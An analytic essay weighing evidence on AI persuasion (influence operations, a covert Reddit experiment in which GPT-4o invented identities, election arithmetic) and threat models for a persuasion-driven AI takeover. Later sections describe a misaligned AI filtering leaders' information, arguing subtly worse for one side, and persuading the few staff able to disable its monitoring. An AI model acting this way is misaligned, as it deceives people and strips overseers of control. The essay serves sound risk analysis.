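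In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people who work in political texting expect chatbots that answer voters' questions to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. For unsolicited messages, the low response rate supports the second view.

### Influence operations without an audience

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns and can lie about who is speaking. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, many of them from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli calls the operations "hilariously" ineffective. The first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community, to 6, for operations that provoke a government response or violence. None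 scored above 2. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These reports are good evidence that fluent text does not attract an audience by itself. They are less informative about the best operations, because OpenAI can report only those it catches. A skilled operator might avoid detection, or run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not observe it. The operations in the first report also used models from 2024 or earlier.

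Tadepalli adds a case from the United States, where an organisation called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured whether they did. Such accounts may also be meant to make an opinion look popular to politicians or journalists, which hundreds of posts can do without persuading ordinary readers.

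### The covert experiment on Reddit

One test outside the laboratory had a very different result. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed people's minds.

The researchers did this without the users' consent, and the AI lied about who it was, claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who answered had offered their opinions for honest debate, and some may have sympathised with suffering the AI had made up. After a public backlash, the researchers abandoned the study and did not publish it, so no journal has reviewed the work behind the 98th percentile figure.

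The design has weaknesses apart from its ethics. The researchers compared AI accounts with whoever else chose to comment, and many of those people were probably not seriously trying to persuade anyone. A high percentile in that group is less impressive than beating a champion debater. Users' public statements that they had changed their minds also don't show how much their views changed, or for how long.

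Linch still takes the study seriously, precisely because of the lies. Real attempts at catastrophic manipulation would be just as dishonest, and researchers who follow the rules can't test them. Linch contrasts the result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics, which put the model at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the two figures measure different things, and Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems to raters is rarely correlated with how much it changes minds. Part of the gap may therefore come from the measure rather than the setting.

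The Reddit result fits the other evidence better than it first appears to. Users of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so the AI already had their attention, and its invented identities gave them a reason to trust it. With that attention and trust, a 2024 AI seems to have done very well at persuading ordinary people who were not taking part in a survey. The weak results elsewhere therefore probably don't mean that AI arguments stop working outside the laboratory.

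### Attention and trust

Tadepalli, Linch and Simon all attribute the gap between experiments and ordinary life mainly to these obstacles. Tadepalli argues that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part. Simon expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, for both good and bad purposes.

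Linch goes further and lowers the estimate of AI's persuasive ability itself, placing current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional because their influence in the world seems so small. AI has beaten expert humans in controlled tests, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Linch's estimate. Linch defines persuasion broadly, so a system that excels at debate but can't get anyone to reply counts as a poor persuader. Linch is only moderately confident in this judgment and thinks experiments may not bring out the latest models' full ability.

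There are fewer direct studies of trust than of attention. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, through either a person or an AI chatbot, about an issue they cared about. The study reports that people reacted less favorably to outreach meant to persuade them and, separately, to outreach that used AI. Reactions to real contact may differ. In the survey experiments of Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that posed as a human. Distrust of AI may therefore matter mostly when people decide whether to reply, and much less once they are talking.

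### When people open the chat themselves

The main reply to the attention argument is that more than a billion people now choose to use AI assistants. Chen and colleagues estimated that the leading chatbots had about 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expected chatbots to become more persuasive as people grew to trust them and became attached to them. They also noted that keeping people talking for so long would be expensive.

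Persuading voters this way would be expensive for a campaign, but not for whoever already controls the assistant. Each conversation with an unpaid Meta user cost $3.68, of which about $3.63 went on advertising and 5 cents on running the model. Without the advertising, and with the same assumed effect, the cost of persuading a voter would fall from $74 to $1. The cost study therefore shows how hard it is for an outsider to reach people, but it is much less informative about a company that runs a popular assistant, or about a misaligned AI working inside one.

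The stealth experiment is the best evidence on that case, and it weakens the reply considerably. Its participants were already using the chatbot, so the persuader didn't have to get them to open it, yet the effect was still about 1 point. Having users is evidently not enough if they rarely discuss what the persuader cares about, or if the persuader has to hide its arguments among other things. Exposure is then limited by how often the subject comes up rather than by how often people open the app. This limit would be weakest on questions that users bring up themselves, such as whom to vote for or whether to trust AI with some task at work, but the experiment did not test those separately.

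The other reply is that campaigns in 2026 used AI badly. They spent most visibly on pictures, which had little to do with the methods that worked in experiments, and their chatbots texted people who had not asked to hear from them. New tools often disappoint until people learn what they are good for. But anyone could explain any failure this way, so the claim needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

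A campaign could run a field experiment on its own chatbot texts. If campaigns only need to use chatbots better, later ones should get more replies and a measurable persuasive effect. If replies stay below 2% while the models keep improving, the obstacle is voters' lack of interest, which more persuasive models will not remove.

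## How much persuasion would a takeover need?

Premise 4 of the ceiling argument is that a takeover by persuasion requires a large shift in public opinion. Testing this premise means comparing how far an AI could shift an electorate with how far it would need to shift it.

### One election, worked through

A persuader's effect on an election is roughly the product of four numbers:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × share who engage × effect × share retained

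Here the effect is the average change among people who have a conversation, and the share retained is the fraction of that change that remains on election day.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts everyone in a state with a million voters. In the campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. In the contest with expert humans, an AI moved people's views on a policy by 12.9 points, and 14% of that effect remained after ten months. If we count each point as one voter in a hundred, the result is

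1 × 0.017 × 12.9 × 0.14 = 0.031 points

or about 310 voters. A sensible campaign would send its texts later. In the experiments with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after one month, which would raise the total to about 880 voters.

The response rate seems typical. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) describes a group supporting a liberal judge that sent AI messages to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or 0.9%. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner in a texting company says that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the company's totals for the year were 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if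 each voter receives several texts.

The 12.9-point effect measures agreement with policies, so it is much too high as an estimate for votes. When Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued about Harris and Trump, each moved preferences by only about 1.5 points. Opponents moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These are still survey answers, and some people who say they have changed their minds will vote as they always have or stay at home.

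A popular AI assistant could have many more conversations than a texting campaign. The next table assumes that half of all voters use the same assistant and that a fifth of those users discuss the election with it in the final month. Both figures are made up. The last two rows show an extreme case, in which every voter has one openly persuasive conversation on the eve of the election. All the rows assume that nobody argues back.

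| Scenario | Reached | Engage | Effect (points) | Retained | Voters won per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, policy effect, ten months later | 100% | 1.7% | 12.9 | 14% | 310 |
| Texts, policy effect, one month later | 100% | 1.7% | 12.9 | 40% | 880 |
| Texts, American candidate effect | 100% | 1.7% | 1.5 | 33% | 84 |
| Assistant, policy effect | 50% | 20% | 12.9 | 40% | 5,200 |
| Assistant, American candidate effect | 50% | 20% | 1.5 | 33% | 500 |
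| Every voter, American candidate effect | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 100% | 15,000 |
| Every voter, Canadian or Polish candidate effect | 100% | 100% | 5 | 100% | 50,000 |

A candidate who leads by half a point among a million voters is 5,000 votes ahead. Each voter who switches to the opponent narrows that lead by two votes, so just over 2,500 switches would reverse the result. Reversing a safe lead of ten points would take just over 50,000.

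None of the texting campaigns would overturn even the half-point lead. The assistant would overturn that lead only if people changed their votes as easily as they change their opinions on policy. No scenario would reverse the ten-point lead, though the last would erase it. But some elections are much closer than half a point. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. Even the smallest effect in the table would have switched about 500 votes to Al Gore there, nearly twice the 269 he needed.

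The assumptions about the assistant are probably generous for now. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, which estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics each week. If each of the 6.5 million questions asked over ten weeks came from a different person, those people would equal about 4% of the roughly 150 million Americans who vote in a presidential election, compared with 10% of voters in the table. The stealth experiment provides another check because it measured the last three factors together. Its hidden arguments moved answers about a policy by about 1 point among all users, which would be 5,000 voters per million if half the electorate used the assistant.

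Because the four factors multiply, a more persuasive AI can't make up for a missing audience. Even a chatbot that permanently won over everyone who replied to its texts would gain at most 17,000 voters per million, and fewer in practice because some who reply already agree. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain 57,000 votes, less than one per 2,000 adults. They thought even this might be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

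### From one election to lasting control

An AI that tipped a close election would not itself govern. The winner could ignore the AI's goals, and would still face courts, a legislature, officials who can refuse orders, and another election a few years later. A takeover would require at least three more things.

A takeover may require repeated success. Suppose an AI needs its allies to win the presidency and both chambers of the legislature at two elections in a row, six contests in all, and can raise their chance in each to 70%. If the contests were independent, the chance of winning all six would be 12%. With a 95% chance in each, it would be 74%, but a persuader who can reverse only close results will rarely have odds that good. The contests are not independent, though. A national swing helps a party everywhere, and a government that wins once can change the rules to make the next victory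 easier.

Another is control of institutions, especially those that can use force. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, far more than a swing of half a point would deliver. Leaders who have turned an election victory into a dictatorship have usually got round such rules. Hitler became chancellor because a few advisers talked President Hindenburg into appointing him. Mass persuasion won the Nazis a large minority of the vote, but not a majority, even in March 1933. They then used arrests, threats and the votes of other parties to get parliament to let the government pass laws by itself.

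Finally, the AI would have to keep its power after people discovered what it was doing. Because a takeover is by definition against people's will, many supporters would turn against the AI once they understood its actions. It could lose its following in a day, rather than over months as the effects of persuasion faded. The AI would be secure only if people could no longer vote out its allies, switch it off or refuse its orders.

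This last requirement also makes persuasion easier in one way, because the effect doesn't have to last. An effect that fades within a month lasts long enough if a government does something irreversible in that time, such as giving an AI control over the systems that could shut it down.

Premise 4 is therefore roughly right about a takeover by mass persuasion alone. The AI would have to win and keep the support of large majorities, despite opposition, until nobody could remove it. The premise is wrong about a takeover that combines persuasion with other means.

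### Acting against one's deepest interests

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that persuasion has a ceiling. As an example, he is confident that not even the most intelligent being in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. On this view, words persuade by appealing to what a listener already believes and wants, so they can't overturn a person's deepest interests.

Prisoners have a strong motive to win over their guards and years to try, yet few talk their way out, which seems to support Caplan. An AI that can only send text may also lack the means to achieve some things, however clever it is, just as the best chess program will lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces.

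But a takeover doesn't require anyone to do something as extreme as suicide. It might need an engineer to approve a software update, a minister to sign a contract and a voter to choose one acceptable candidate over another. All of them could believe they were serving their own interests. An assistant could also say far more than ten words. Someone who had one conversation a day with the unrestricted AI from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would read nearly 700,000 words in a year.

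Over years rather than seconds, human leaders have persuaded followers to give up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives. They have usually relied on more than words. Charles Manson, whose followers committed murder for him, also used drugs and power games. An AI would need human helpers to do the same. Caplan is probably right about short messages and extreme acts, but people might well agree to many other requests that would be useful to an AI.

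### Rivals who push back

A different argument for a ceiling is based on competition within society. The friend in the LessWrong essay mentioned earlier compared power to an efficient market, where bargains disappear because so many traders are looking for them. If a new method of persuasion began to win power easily, rivals would copy it or warn people about it.

AI could strengthen this check. Suppose one party's chatbot wins 50,000 voters per million, as in the last row of the table. If the other party's chatbot talks to the same voters and is equally persuasive, the net gain is zero. If it is half as persuasive, the net gain is 25,000. The gain depends on how much more persuasive one side's chatbot is than the other's, and that difference may be small when every large party can rent the best models. If so, even a very high ceiling on persuasion would matter little in a contested election.

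But rivals may be renting the same system. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have equal access to the most persuasive AI, the companies that build it may gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model could more subtly influence the outcome by arguing slightly less well for one side. Both sides would find this hard to detect, because each would see only its own conversations.

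Opposition also requires somebody to notice the persuasion and have a reason to resist it. Election campaigns meet both conditions because each candidate employs staff to answer the other. Many decisions that would matter to an AI have no such opponents. Nobody campaigns against a company's plan to let an AI manage its servers, and the managers who approve it may hear only from people and systems that favour the plan.

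### Leaders who rose with human skill

The LessWrong author replied to the friend that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained enormous power with only human abilities, so an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to do the same. It could help a human ally take over a country, who could then, as dictator, order people to build whatever infrastructure and weapons the AI needed.

We remember the few persuasive leaders who won power and forget the many with similar talents who failed. If luck and circumstance decided which of them won, their victories reveal little about persuasive skill. The Depression, for example, probably did far more for Hitler's party than his speeches did. Top chess players win consistently across tournaments, but hardly any politician has risen to supreme power in several political systems. Napoleon seized power twice, though both times in France. These men also commanded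 soldiers or armed followers, so we can't tell from their success what words alone can achieve.

The author argues that luck matters less to someone who can wait and try often. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity, and an AI could be just as patient. It could also support many would-be leaders at once and drop those who made no progress. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others, supporting 1,000 of them would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

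But the same arithmetic applies to getting caught. If each of the 1,000 allies had only a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 23,000. The strategy is much safer if the allies don't know they are part of a scheme, for example if each just has an unusually good AI adviser. So history shows that human-level skill can be enough in the right circumstances, but not that anyone, human or AI, can reliably bring those circumstances about.

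### Offering people what they want

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is good for them and show them the evidence. An AI that was very good at finding such actions, and chose the ones that also helped itself, would be very persuasive without any trickery. Binder treats this as a lower bound on the AI's persuasiveness, since any manipulation would add to it, and expects even this bound to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent AI.

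Two parties may have few deals to offer each other, so Binder compares the most powerful persuaders to market makers. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps the difference. A persuader can do something similar with favours. If Ana wants something that Ben has, and Ben wants something that Carl has, a person who knows all three can arrange an exchange and earn everyone's gratitude. The number of possible exchanges grows quickly with the number of people whose wishes the persuader knows.

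Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s, as the biographer Robert Caro tells it. The Democratic leader took blame but had almost no formal power, and the previous two had lost their seats. Johnson noticed that the Senate gave out committee places largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they cared little about. He treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. He also found out who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but kept dealing with him because they benefited.

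An AI could keep track of far more people than Johnson could, and its expertise would often let it solve their problems itself. Each success would bring it more users, who would reveal more about what they wanted. Binder thinks people might accept its offers even if they all wished it had less power. A person who refuses a good deal loses the whole benefit but does almost nothing to limit the AI if everyone else accepts.

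If Binder is right, research on attitude change is a poor guide to this kind of influence, because Johnson didn't need to change anyone's opinions. Arguably this is trade rather than persuasion, but that is hardly reassuring if the AI gains power either way.

Binder considers competition the main check. Rival AIs could make better offers, so each would capture less of the gain, and people might have their own trusted AI compare the offers. But a slightly better AI would find better deals and could use the proceeds to improve further until it was far ahead of the others, though Binder does not claim that this must happen.

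A more serious objection is that this kind of influence lasts only while people still need the dealmaker, and they can take back much of what they gave. Johnson lost most of his hold over the Senate when he became vice president in 1961, because he no longer had the leader's favours to give. An AI whose influence depended on serving people's interests would also have a strong reason to keep serving them. To take over, it would have to use its position to gain something people could not take back, and the deals would then no longer be good for them. Binder's argument is therefore stronger on how an AI might gain influence than on how it would make that influence permanent.

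### Advisers who decide what leaders see

An AI that a leader relies on for information can filter what the leader learns, a power no canvasser has. Imagine a minister whose AI assistant summarises reports, sorts messages from the public and prepares the arguments on each side of a decision. To make the minister distrust a particular colleague, the assistant could mention that colleague's mistakes a little more often, leave out the successes and give a weak version of the other side when asked for it. None of this would require great eloquence, and after months of good advice on other matters, the minister would have little reason to check.

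Such a role is becoming realistic. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The stealth chatbot probably failed because its users seldom raised the subject it was meant to influence them on. An official's AI adviser wouldn't have that problem, because its job would be to discuss the official's decisions.

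But leaders have always had biased advisers. Generals exaggerate threats and economists have political loyalties, yet democracies have survived both. Leaders know that advisers have interests, and they listen to several. Developers can also give an AI adviser thousands of invented cases and look for a consistent slant, which nobody can do with a general.

The comparison with human advisers has limits. A biased general influences one department, while a single model might advise thousands of officials across many departments, along with the colleagues they would ask for a second opinion. Leaders have also been able to follow most of their human advisers' reasoning. If decisions became too fast or too technical for anyone to follow the AI's reasoning, leaders would have to either trust its conclusions or ignore them, and ignoring them would usually mean losing excellent advice. This danger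 therefore depends less on how persuasive an AI is than on how much people let it judge for them.

### A few well-placed people

All the election figures above are averages over large groups, which don't limit what can happen to particular members. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, five of whom can switch off the software that monitors its AI. If the AI persuaded those five to do so and had no effect on the other 995, its average effect would be half a percentage point. An experiment the size of those in this field would probably miss that effect, yet the monitoring would be off. If the AI instead persuaded 130 of the other employees and none of the five, its average effect would be 26 times as large, but the monitoring would stay on.

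An AI that needs to persuade only a few people can also choose them. It can look for people who are lonely, ambitious, resentful or already sympathetic, and spend months on each, which would be impractical for a campaign that has to win millions of votes. Some of its targets would be people whose job is to check it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the judgment of the humans who audit it.

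Writers on AI risk have long considered dangers from persuasion other than converting a majority. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools could contribute to a catastrophe by making society worse at reasoning together, even without a general AI that pursued its own goals. In a 2021 essay, Beth Barnes also treated AI persuasion as a danger partly separate from an AI seeking power for itself.

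*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, but its reasoning bears directly on premise 4. People planning a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work, a small group that controlled the systems could do without most of that cooperation. The number of people someone has to persuade to take power therefore falls as institutions hand more of their work to AI systems, even if nobody becomes more persuasive.

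None of this shows that targeted persuasion would succeed. The experiments tested ordinary members of the public on questions where changing their minds had little consequence for them. An official who guards something important may know the subject better, be trained to spot manipulation, and risk prison by giving in. A failed attempt is also riskier for the AI than a mass message that a voter deletes, because an engineer who refuses to disable a safeguard can report the request.

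Institutions can make a takeover require more persuasion by requiring several people to agree. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one official, and three had to approve a decision independently, its chance of persuading all three would be one in a thousand. That protection shrinks if all three get their briefings from the same assistant, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others.
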